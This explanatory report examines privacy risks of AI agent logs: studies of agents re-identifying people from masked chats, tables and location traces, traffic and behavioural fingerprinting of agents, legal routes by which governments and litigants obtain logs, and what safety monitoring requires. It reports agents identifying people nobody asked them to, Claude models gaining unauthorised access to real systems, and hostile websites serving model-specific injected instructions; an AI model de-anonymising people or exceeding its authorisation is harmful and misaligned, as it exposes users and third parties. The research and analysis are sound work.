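The researchers tested this on interviews that Anthropic had published, in which an AI interviewer asked scientists how they used AI in their work. The published versions leave out names, advisers and publication titles. The Gemini agent linked six interviews to specific scientists. Descriptions of methods and equipment pointed to a narrow research field, and details about the person's role and the project's timing then ruled out others working on the topic. One scientist had described a research philosophy on a public profile in nearly the same words as in the interview.

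A separate study by Li also identified six people from these interviews. Neither study disclosed the names, so nobody can tell whether both identified the same six. Scientists are probably easier to identify than most people, since they publish detailed descriptions of their work under their own names.

The test on ChatGPT conversations was closer to everyday use and much less successful. A language model selected 30 conversations that touched on private matters from 1,916 sessions. The researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 to the agent together. The agent started from a rough location and an affiliation, narrowed the search by role and research topic, and then compared publications and dates with public career histories. It identified one person, and the researchers could confirm the name because the logs came from their own group, with at most 12 possible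 users. Most of the other conversations led only to a broad group of people.

These case studies show that such identification happens, but they cannot show how often. The ChatGPT result suggests that many conversations don't contain enough detail to identify the user. Calder's agent log contains much more, including a home address that the same masking would leave in place. However, the researchers did not test logs of personal agents, so this comparison is an inference.

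### Identification that nobody requested

An agent can also identify someone by accident. A company might ask an agent to compare an anonymous customer survey with its sales records, without wanting to know who wrote which answer. The agent may still match answers to individual customers while looking for patterns.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* includes a controlled test called InferLink. Each case has two tables of ten invented people, and exactly one person appears in both. One table identifies people, for instance by customer number, while the other is anonymous. The tables share five columns, and rare values in two of them can single out the person who appears in both.

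The researchers created 60 pairs of tables and made three requests about each pair. The first was an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. The second was to find anyone who appeared in both tables, and the third was to find a specified person in the anonymous table. The researchers then repeated the test with a privacy instruction not to link the tables to identify people and to offer group statistics instead. In the results below, the arrows show the change with this instruction. The usefulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the agent completed the task.

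| Request | Claude 4.5: person identified | Claude 4.5: usefulness | GPT-5: person identified | GPT-5: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| Find anyone in both tables | 92% → 7% | 0.98 → 0.82 | 85% → 0% | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| Find a specified person | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |

Without the instruction, Claude 4.5 identified the overlapping person in about three quarters of the ordinary analyses, although no one had asked it to. GPT-5 did this far less often, but it usually complied when asked.

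The privacy instruction prevented nearly all of this but made the models somewhat less useful. Usefulness fell most when the user asked Claude 4.5 to find a specified person, because the model also refused legitimate parts of the task. The instruction is meant to stop the model from finding that person, so the ordinary analyses are a fairer measure of what a well-meaning user would lose. In those analyses, the usefulness score fell by 0.05 for Claude 4.5 and 0.10 for GPT-5.

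A company that runs agents over its own records could reasonably accept that loss. The instruction won't stop someone who wants to identify people, because they control the agent's instructions and can leave it out. The models' safety training offered little protection in these tests. The highest refusal rate was 25%, for GPT-5, when the request specified a target and the shared details were places and times. The researchers suspect that this combination looked more like tracking someone.

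InferLink is also simpler than real data. Each table has only ten people and there is one clear overlap, so the agent never has to choose between two people who are nearly alike.

### Naming people from their movements

Studies of unicity in location data test whether a record is unique, but don't try to name the person it belongs to. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) did look for names. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to let the researchers try to identify them from their home and work addresses. For each participant, the researchers simulated three weeks of phone locations around the person's real home and, if they had one, workplace. They added gaps, measurement errors and invented leisure stops.

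The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, received only the coordinates and could use only public sources. They inferred which places were the home and the workplace, looked up the buildings, and searched for a person connected with them. Checks between these stages stopped the process when the evidence was too weak. The researchers had developed the system on six other traces and did not adjust it after seeing the participants' results.

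Some people cannot be found this way because they have little public information online. The researchers therefore searched by hand to see whether each of the 43 participants could be identified. They concluded that 25 could be named, two could be traced only to a household, and 16 could not be identified.

The agents correctly named 18 people, which is 42% of all participants and 72% of the 25 who could be named. They also gave one wrong name, that of someone they had mistakenly matched to the participant's address. In two other cases, they found the right household but not the individual, which would still reveal a surname. In two more, they found the right person but judged the evidence insufficient.

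Each attempt cost an average of $2.24 and took 17 minutes without human involvement. The 43 attempts cost about $96 in total, or a little over $5 per correct name. At the same rates, a thousand traces would cost $2,240 and yield about 420 correct names and 23 wrong ones. A sample of 43 is too small for a forecast, but these figures give a rough sense of scale. The people wrongly named could face consequences for someone else's movements.

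A buyer of location data could try to name only the people of interest. Journalists have described one commercial dataset with more than 50 billion location points from 12 million American phones. At $2.24 an attempt, trying to name every owner would cost about $27 million. Trying to name only the owners of 200 phones recorded at a particular clinic would cost less than $450.

Earlier methods were much less successful. As Thees and colleagues recount, John Krumm collected two weeks of GPS data from 172 drivers for a 2007 study, inferred where they lived and looked up the addresses in a free online directory. He could name about 5% of them this way. The software of the time was poor at turning coordinates into addresses, and 43% of the home addresses that the drivers reported had no directory listing.

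Krumm's 5% is a share of all the drivers, so the closer comparison is with the Swiss study's figure for all participants, 42%. Thees and colleagues instead compare it with their 72%, which covers only some participants. Even the closer comparison is rough, because Krumm used real GPS traces and the Swiss study used simulated ones. Real traces may contain noise that makes an address harder to find, or visits to a club or place of worship that make the person easier to find.

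The Swiss setting also made identification easier. The agents used a federal register of buildings to check how many dwellings a building had, and therefore whether an address was likely to point to one household. Of the 43 participants, 21 lived in single-household buildings. The 19 who appeared in a public residential register were easier to identify than the others. The success rate could be considerably lower in a country without such registers, or among people who mostly live in large apartment blocks.

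The researchers ran each case only once and did not compare the agents with a human investigator, although they expect a person would take longer. The directories the agents consulted try to block automated visitors, which might slow a search for thousands of people. The result also depends on the model's safety rules, but an attacker could avoid a provider's rules and records by running an openly available model on their own computer.

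The most important finding for agent logs may be that much of the work went into establishing an address. Someone with Calder's log could skip that step and start by finding out who lives there. Low costs also make it harder to call such a log anonymised, because people are much more likely to try to identify someone when it costs a few dollars than when it takes a specialist several days.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

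Some observers can learn about an agent's user without obtaining the log. When Calder sends her agent a request, encryption hides the text from other people on the same Wi-Fi network and from her internet provider. They can still see the size, direction and timing of the packets, the small units in which data crosses a network.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what the patterns in an agent's network traffic reveal in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. An agent that calls a slow outside service and then returns an image produces different bursts and pauses from one that only writes text. AI providers already group and pad pieces of text before sending them, which makes it hard to reconstruct the words from packet sizes but leaves the overall pattern of bursts and pauses visible.

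The researchers studied 50 popular custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for one purpose, such as drawing diagrams or finding research papers. An automated browser sent each up to 150 different prompts while the researchers recorded the encrypted traffic. They divided each recording into 1,800 slices of time, counted the packets and bytes travelling in each direction, and trained a neural network on the counts.

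The network identified which of the 50 agents was in use with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of identifications that are right with the share of true cases found. The score fell only to 0.848 when the traffic also included agents outside the 50. Agents with unusual tools were the easiest to identify, while those that mainly produced text were more often confused with one another.

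The agents someone uses can reveal something about them. Researchers had a language model assess 12,432 custom GPTs with more than 1,000 conversations each. It judged that use alone would directly indicate the user's occupation for 3,184 of them, something specific about the user's health for 110, and a political orientation for 25.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer people's occupations, using survey answers instead of captured traffic. They asked 49 people to rank the five agents they would use most at work from a list of 55. They then added errors to the rankings to imitate mistakes in recognising traffic, and used a database of work activities to estimate each person's occupational group. The correct group, out of about a dozen, was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time.

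That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because managers, technologists and clerical or service workers made up 33 of the 49 participants, so always guessing those three groups would have been right 67% of the time. The method's single best guess is better evidence. It was correct in 46.3% of cases, compared with 27% for always guessing "manager". The rankings therefore contain information about people's work, but 49 survey answers are a weak basis for estimating how well an eavesdropper would do.

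For the traffic tests, the researchers also assumed that the user was talking to one agent at a time and doing nothing else online, and they tested agents with narrow purposes. Calder uses one general agent for her groceries, her medicine and her legal trouble, so recognising the agent would reveal little about her. Recognising what it was doing might reveal more. The researchers could distinguish broad kinds of activity, such as producing an image or calling an outside service, with an F1 score of around 0.9, but they could not tell what the activity was about.

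Someone with a pseudonymous log has to find out whose it is, but Calder's internet provider already knows her name from her bill and wants to learn what she does. Removing names from the log therefore doesn't protect against an observer on the network. AI companies could send dummy packets or make the timing of packets more even, but this would use more data or slow the service down.

### Websites that recognise the agent

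The websites that an agent visits can observe it more closely, because a script on the page can record clicks, scrolling and typing. *Known By Their Actions* found that this behaviour can reveal which model the agent runs on. The study trained a program on the actions and pauses of 14 models carrying out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. The F1 score reached 0.96 for the most recognisable model. Averaged over all the models and the four sets of tasks, it was 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.72 after 100.

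The program had learned to recognise a model working through one piece of browser-control software. When the researchers switched to different software, its accuracy fell almost to chance, but training it on examples from both restored much of the lost accuracy. Adding random pauses between actions also lowered its accuracy, until the researchers retrained it on traffic with such pauses.

Recognising commercial products appears to be easier. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a test website where seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and wrote in a forum. Their program used only typing, scrolling and mouse movements, and it distinguished the agents from the students and from one another almost perfectly. For example, the agents' pointers jumped straight to each button, while the students' pointers travelled across the page. The program's F1 score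 dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80 when it was tested on a kind of task absent from its training.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, classified sessions from six types of agent without error, using behaviour on the page and technical details of the connection. They collected only about 30 sessions for each type, all on the same set of test pages, so the result may not hold on the open web.

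None of this identifies the user, because many people use the same agent. If a service had a million users spread evenly over 14 models, recognising the model would still leave about 71,000 candidates. The main danger *Known By Their Actions* raises is to the agent's security. A hostile website that identifies the visiting model can serve it hidden instructions known to work on that model, which might make the agent disclose private information.

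The type of agent can still help identify someone, as one more piece of auxiliary information. Suppose a rail company's records show which kind of agent, if any, bought each of the 300 tickets for Calder's train, and her manager knows which kind she uses. If only two other passengers used the same kind, the manager has three candidates instead of 300.

Whether a website can recognise a user's computer also depends on where the agent runs. Wang and colleagues found that most agents running on a user's own computer had browser settings that matched that computer's, including its screen size and operating system. A website that already recognises Calder's laptop by its settings could probably still do so while an agent was in control. Cloud agents show the settings of the provider's machine instead, and one of them, Manus, showed the same kind of Linux system in about 97% of its tasks.

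An agent that moves through pages in its own way may conceal some of its user's browsing habits, which could even make the user harder to recognise. Kang and colleagues cite research by Crichton and colleagues on the browsing behaviour of 150,000 people over two years. Behaviour and browser settings together identified individuals among 100,000 users with an F1 score of 0.869. But the user still decides which shops and clinics the agent deals with, and grocery orders alone were enough to recognise many returning customers.

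For many errands, the agent gives the website the user's name, so the website doesn't have to infer it. The rail company learns Calder's name when the agent fills in the passenger form, and the pharmacy needs it to hand over the prescription.

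## Who can obtain the logs

The company that runs Ruth Calder's agent knows her name, and so would her employer if the account belonged to her workplace. Anyone who gets her log from either of them can get her name with it, so many of the people who might want the log do not have to work out who she is.

*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports on a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, academics and civil society groups. One speaker, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, noted that an agent connected to email, workplace messaging or a browser may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials. Governments may not be able to get all of this, because a company can disclose only what it has kept and can answer a demand about one person only if it can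 link the data to that person.

| Route | What must be in storage | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Demand about a named user | Records linked to that user's account | A judge, where the law requires one; the company, if the demand is defective; the user, if told in time |
| Reverse search | Many users' records, searchable by content, place or time | A judge or the company; users rarely know |
| Civil discovery | A copy held by the user, the provider or another company | Whoever receives the request can object, and a judge decides |
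| Legal hold | Data that the company has now or will receive | The company can contest the order; most users have no say |
| Secret intelligence order | Records linked to the target's account | The company can go to court; the user does not know |
| Purchase | A copy held by someone willing to sell | The seller |
| Employer access | Transcripts or event records from a workplace account | The employer sets the rules; the employee has little say |
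| Breach | Any copy that a thief can read | Nobody |

### Demands about a named user

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs most demands for one person's records. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the legal document the government needs depends on the kind of data, ranging from a subpoena to a search warrant. A warrant is harder to get because a judge must first find probable cause to believe the search will produce evidence of a crime.

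Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed, but the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it still requires a warrant for prompts and responses. She points out that courts have for more than 20 years treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end. They have also treated search queries and text typed into web forms, which are much like prompts, as the contents of that communication.

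The federal government seems to agree, since investigators cited the Act when they applied for a ChatGPT user's data in 2025. Pfefferkorn concedes, however, that they may have copied the wording from an older application. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

On this reading, Calder's instructions, the emails her agent opened and its screenshots would count as content. Her name, payment details and internet address would not, so a subpoena could be enough to get them. The list of tools her agent called, with the times, is harder to classify because it contains no messages, but an entry such as "pharmacy, 07:04" reveals more about her than a billing address does.

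OpenAI (2026) publishes its conditions for government requests. In the United States, it requires a warrant or equivalent for content, and at least a subpoena for other data. The request must unambiguously identify the accounts and specify a time period. OpenAI notifies the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or in exceptional circumstances such as an emergency. While an agency seeks a warrant, it can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90. If OpenAI preserved Calder's data this way, deleting her history would not remove the preserved copy.

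A user can try to have a court cancel a warrant for their logs, but only if they learn of it before the logs are disclosed. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* cites a New York case, *United States v. Kim*, in which prosecutors in June 2026 opposed a motion to cancel a warrant on OpenAI for the defendant's prompts.

### Searches that start from a prompt

Sometimes investigators know what a person did but not who the person is. In a reverse search, the government demands the identities of users who did a particular thing, such as entering a certain prompt or visiting a certain place.

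In September 2025 federal authorities obtained what appears to be the first known warrant of this kind for a chatbot. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting with the administrator of websites that hosted images of child sexual abuse. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared two prompts and the answers. In one prompt, the administrator had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The exchanges had nothing to do with the crime, but the investigators expected OpenAI to be able to find the account they came from.

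According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant specified the Sherlock Holmes prompt, an approximate date of 18 April 2025 and ChatGPT's responses. It ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's names, login details, session histories, internet addresses and other identifying information for that month. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, reports that OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The government arrested a suspect, and Abdalla says the request helped solve the case.

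Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited. The affidavit gave ample reason to link one user to the websites, and hardly anyone else could have entered that prompt and received those long answers. She contrasts it with a demand to identify everyone who searched for the address of a burned building. That demand might identify the arsonist, but it would also identify party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering a pizza.

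She is concerned about later warrants, and asks whether judges will approve broader ones and whether prosecutors will look for a judge who does. OpenAI requires a demand to identify the accounts unambiguously, but it is unclear how the company would apply that rule to a prompt that many people had entered. In her 2026 article she adds that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list every account used to enter it.

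Agent logs would let police run reverse searches on what people did as well as what they asked. Police could ask for everyone whose agent bought a ticket for Calder's train, ordered lamotrigine from the pharmacy on Hope Street or wrote to a particular lawyer. The train search might return up to 300 people, nearly all of them irrelevant to the investigation. The lawyer search could expose people who had good reason to keep their legal problems private.

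Unlike a demand for a named person's file, a reverse search requires a way to search everyone's files. Google lost that ability for location history in July 2025, when it moved the data from its own servers to users' phones. By then police had come to rely on these searches. Google received its first warrant for data on all the phones in an area in 2016. It received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and they eventually made up over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

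### What Carpenter and Chatrie protect

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, but for decades it did little to protect records held by companies. Under the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a company cannot expect it to remain private from the government. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. If applied without limits, it would leave an agent's logs unprotected, because the user gives everything in them to a provider.

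In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited police access to records held by companies. Police had used a court order that was easier to get than a warrant to obtain records of the antennas a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search under the Fourth Amendment. It reasoned that the records revealed far more about a person than bank slips did, and that people do not really choose to share their location with a phone company because they can hardly take part in modern life without a phone.

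The latest ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019, police had no suspect and obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to say whose phones were in an area at a certain time. Google first supplied location data, without names, for phones within 150 metres of the bank during the hour around the robbery. Police narrowed the list and received two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including those outside the area. Google then gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

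Removing the names protected people only until police asked for the names, because Google still knew who owned each phone. The data from the middle step also showed people's trips to private homes, a school and a hospital.

On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that the police had carried out a search, even though they obtained only two hours of data. It rejected the government's argument that users give up their privacy by letting Google record their location. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but, CyberScoop reports, would have reached it by treating the location history as Chatrie's property. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, warning that the decision would send "seismic waves" through the law.

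The Court likened location history to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. This comparison may be the most relevant part of the decision for agent users. Calder's log, for example, contains copies of her emails and her calendar. The Court also declined to make a phone feature's protection depend merely on whether the user had to switch it on.

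A prosecutor could still argue that people choose to use an agent and can easily live without one. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether chatbot users can expect their histories to be private from the government. *Chatrie* concerned location data, so it does not directly settle that question, but it considerably weakens the prosecutor's argument.

The justices also left it to a lower court to decide whether the geofence warrant itself was valid. Another federal appeals court had ruled in 2024 that a geofence warrant was too general to be lawful. The law firm ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) concludes that it is still unresolved whether searches based on what users did or typed are lawful. It adds that courts may now require a warrant for some sensitive data other than content, which police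 have been able to get with a lesser court order. Such data might include a list of the clinics and lawyers an agent had contacted.

### Chat histories as evidence

Police can often obtain logs without going to the provider. The Washington Post investigation *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) found chatbot logs cited in 12 US court cases over two years, and many of the transcripts came from the users' own devices. The number of cases involving such logs is probably higher, since police and litigants do not have to present everything they collect.

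In one case, police in Missouri suspected a student of damaging 17 cars, and he agreed to let them search his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT on the night of the damage whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty. Even a strict provider can't prevent this kind of search if the history is still open in an app on the phone. Michael Price, an advocate for defence lawyers, told the Post that most people consent when police ask.

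Civil lawsuits expose chats through discovery, when each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. After a teenager sued social media companies over addiction, the companies' lawyers put his conversations with ChatGPT about his father in the public record. In Michigan, a tire salesman's former employer found that he had asked ChatGPT whether his email provider could recover deleted messages. The judge treated his conduct as compelling evidence that he had deliberately withheld information, and awarded the employer legal fees.

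Courts have not agreed on how far to protect people's conversations with AI systems. In February 2026, a New York judge let prosecutors use conversations in which Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, had discussed his defence with Anthropic's Claude. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to consult it. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) describes a ruling from the same month in which a Michigan judge protected a litigant's ChatGPT queries under the work-product doctrine, which covers material that people prepare for a lawsuit.

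The Michigan litigant was representing herself in an employment discrimination case, according to a NAAG *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026) for state attorneys general. Calder could end up in a similar dispute, where her messages to the lawyer would probably have stronger protection than her late-night question to the agent about seizures and dismissal, though both are in the same log.

A litigant can also ask the provider for the logs. OpenAI (2026) has a separate process for civil requests and promises to notify users before disclosing their data, where this is legally possible and appropriate.

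### The New York Times preservation order

A legal hold is a duty, often ordered by a court, to preserve data that would otherwise be deleted. The best-known one for chatbot data came from a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 and that other newspapers joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence, and in 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to set aside all output logs that it would normally have deleted. Users who had nothing to do with the case therefore could not rely on OpenAI's usual deletion schedule when they deleted a private chat.

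The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep most of the data it had already set aside. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the exception was data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and OpenAI also had to keep preserving output from certain accounts. An October update to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) states that the Times was still demanding that OpenAI keep a set of user data from April to September.

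Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the publishers also filed a motion for the conversations themselves in July 2025. On 7 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she declined to reconsider in December, finding that OpenAI had not shown how the disclosure put users' privacy at risk. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026.

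Stein accepted that users have sincere privacy interests in their chats. According to the National Law Review, he thought those interests were protected well enough because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds, OpenAI would remove personal details, and a court order restricted the use of the evidence. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls because users had voluntarily submitted their chats to OpenAI.

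Removing personal details is probably the weakest of these measures. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, an agent named one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations. The rate would be much lower in an ordinary sample, because all 30 conversations touched on private matters. But even if only one conversation in 100,000 led to a name, anyone who tried could identify 200 people from 20 million conversations. The restrictions on who may use the evidence, and how, are therefore very important.

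In July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence (Stanciuc, 2026, *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case*). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* specifies that the accusation includes deleting conversation logs. A company in this position has a strong incentive to keep too much data, since its opponents can portray ordinary deletion as destroying evidence. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge would decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

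### Secret orders, purchases, employers and breaches

US intelligence agencies can demand content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and limited information about a user's identity through national security letters. Anthropic reports these demands after a year's delay and only as a range. For 2024 it reported between 0 and 99 demands, covering between 0 and 99 accounts, so the public cannot tell whether it received any. A provider can challenge a demand in court, but the user usually never learns of the demand.

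Agencies can also buy data instead of making a legal demand for it. An advisory report to the US Director of National Intelligence, released in 2023, acknowledged that intelligence agencies buy large amounts of commercially available information about people, including location data. *Chatrie* concerned data that police had compelled a company to disclose. ZwillGen notes that the ruling does not settle what kind of consent would allow a company to share or sell location data.

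The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not sell data to advertisers, but other software can see the same conversations. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that a free VPN browser extension had been copying its users' chats with ChatGPT, Claude and other services and passing them to an affiliated data broker. Koi's finding concerned chatbots, but an extension that can read the page might capture an agent's work in the same way.

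Employers can obtain logs from a workplace account without a warrant or a purchase, because they manage the account. An employee can keep personal errands out of the account but usually has no right to refuse the employer access to what is in it. Police or litigants can also seek the logs from the employer. Anthropic encourages government agencies to request data directly from its business customers where possible, and an employer may be less willing than an AI company to resist a demand or to tell the employee about it.

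A thief can obtain logs if someone who holds a readable copy makes a mistake. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported the problem, but it is unknown whether anyone else had copied the data first.

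### An Irish order and a Chinese demand

OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, which requires an order from an Irish judge before it gives data to the Irish authorities. Police elsewhere normally have to go through their own government, which asks Ireland for help. The company may sometimes answer a foreign demand directly, if doing so is consistent with Irish and EU law and with international human rights norms.

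The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from August 2026, gives authorities a faster way to obtain data across borders. They can order a service provider in another member state to produce it, usually within ten days. A judge must approve an order for content. The regulation covers specific types of online service, and it is not yet clear how it applies to some kinds of AI agent.

China gives its authorities much broader powers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations, and allows fines for those that refuse. The agencies must follow approval procedures, but these do not require an independent judge's consent.

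A French user's log and a Chinese user's log could contain the same errands and sit in similar databases, but a judge and the company can each reject a demand for the French user's log. The Chinese user has no comparable safeguard once the company holds a readable copy. How often the Chinese authorities use these powers to obtain chatbot or agent data is not public, so this paragraph compares legal powers, not actual surveillance.

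### How often governments ask

The figures below are from OpenAI's report for late 2024, its report for late 2025 and, for the latest period, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Period | Requests for data other than content | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

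The total rose roughly elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 to 794. It is still tiny for a service that Pfefferkorn describes as reaching a tenth of the world's population every week. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, but only one of the ten emergency requests. The Post's article mentions disclosures from more than 80 accounts in that period, a figure that covers only content. Other requests produced data on 307 accounts.

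Anthropic received far fewer requests. It reported none for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and 20 for other data, covering 55 accounts. It provided data in response to both content requests and seven of the 20 others. It also received seven requests to preserve data. These were the newest figures on Anthropic's transparency page when the company updated it in July 2026.

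Counts of government requests can understate how many people are affected, because one reverse search could cover thousands. They also omit searches of users' phones, evidence from civil cases and the reports that companies make on their own initiative. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. These reports far outnumber the government's demands, though they may not include whole conversations.

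### Legitimate use and documented misuse

Access to logs can prevent serious harm. In 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend. Police found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages, and he pleaded guilty to charges that included stalking. Months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the account of the person now accused of it, but had not alerted the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised.

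The ChatGPT warrant also had a clear justification, since it served a child-safety investigation, named a specific prompt and sought a single account. A government could use the same technique to find out who had asked about a protest or an abortion. Pfefferkorn raises this possibility as a question for OpenAI, and the digital rights group EFF uses similar prompts to illustrate why police should need a warrant for chat logs, but neither describes an actual case.

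Evidence of such uses comes from other kinds of data, and not all of it concerns governments.

| People at risk | AI logs | Location or search data |
|---|---|---|
| Protesters | No case among those the Post or the Congressional Research Service describes | In 2020, Minneapolis police obtained a geofence warrant covering people near a vandalised shop during protests over the killing of George Floyd |
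| Patients | No case among those sources | Mississippi prosecutors used a woman's searches for abortion pills in a murder case after her pregnancy ended at home, and later dropped the charge |
| Journalists' sources | No case among those sources | In 2022, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, admitted that employees had used reporters' internet addresses to try to find who was leaking to them |

The Minneapolis police were investigating a crime, and whether their warrant was a misuse depends partly on how many peaceful protesters it exposed. ByteDance's employees had no such justification. They already had access to the data and used it against people reporting on the company.

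The lack of documented cases involving AI logs is only weak reassurance. Chatbots are newer than location tracking, agents are newer still, and Pfefferkorn notes that other warrants to OpenAI may remain under seal. An agent log would also make each of these searches easier. If the log contained a clinic appointment, police looking for patients would not have to infer the visit from a phone's location.

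## What safety monitoring needs from the logs

Ruth Calder would be safest if her provider kept no logs, because nobody can demand, steal or sell a log that does not exist. AI companies object that they need records to catch people who use agents for crime and agents that do damage on their own. Both dangers are real, but detecting them requires different records, and neither task requires everything in Calder's log.

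### Four purposes

| Purpose | Fields needed | How long | Must a person read them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping misuse by users | Prompts, outputs and tool calls, linked by account and time; sign-in details | Weeks | Only the cases that automated checks flag |
| Catching an agent's own harmful errors | The user's instructions and limits, each action with its arguments, approvals | Minutes to days | Usually not, if the user receives an alert |
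| Investigating an incident | The full record of the accounts involved, including tool results | Until the investigation ends, which may take months | Yes |
| Meeting legal duties | Whatever the law specifies | At least six months under the EU AI Act; other laws vary | Sometimes |

Apart from the six months, these periods are estimates, because companies publish how long they keep logs but not the shortest period that would be enough for safety monitoring.

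To stop misuse, a provider has to judge what a user is trying to do, which usually means examining the text. According to OpenAI's rules for developers, its monitoring logs can contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmless or suspicious. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default. A provider may be able to detect a stolen account with less data, because a thief is likely to sign in from a new place or send far more requests than the owner did.

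An agent can also do harm that its user never wanted. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* links to a report of three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. To catch such errors, a monitor has to compare what the user allowed with what the agent did, which is difficult when the log does not link a message to the request that authorised its recipient. If Calder's agent had sent her sick-leave letters to the wrong law firm, a check on the recipient could have caught the mistake without using the other 19 emails the agent had opened. The check would have to run before the message went out, because storing the log for a month would only help to explain the mistake afterwards.

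Investigators need much more detail about far fewer people. After an attack, they have to work out which systems the attacker reached and whom to warn, so they may need every tool result from the accounts involved. A provider can preserve the logs from those accounts and let the rest expire. However, it can preserve only the logs it still has when somebody notices the attack, which is the main argument for storing everyone's logs for a while.

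US law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, even if they have promised to store nothing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the company keeps images flagged as possible abuse material for staff to review, including for customers with zero data retention.

### Harm spread over many requests

The simplest monitor checks each request as it arrives and then discards it. Safety checks under zero data retention have worked this way, and they can stop a request that is harmful by itself. They miss harm that is spread across several requests that each look innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access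 or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a student, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

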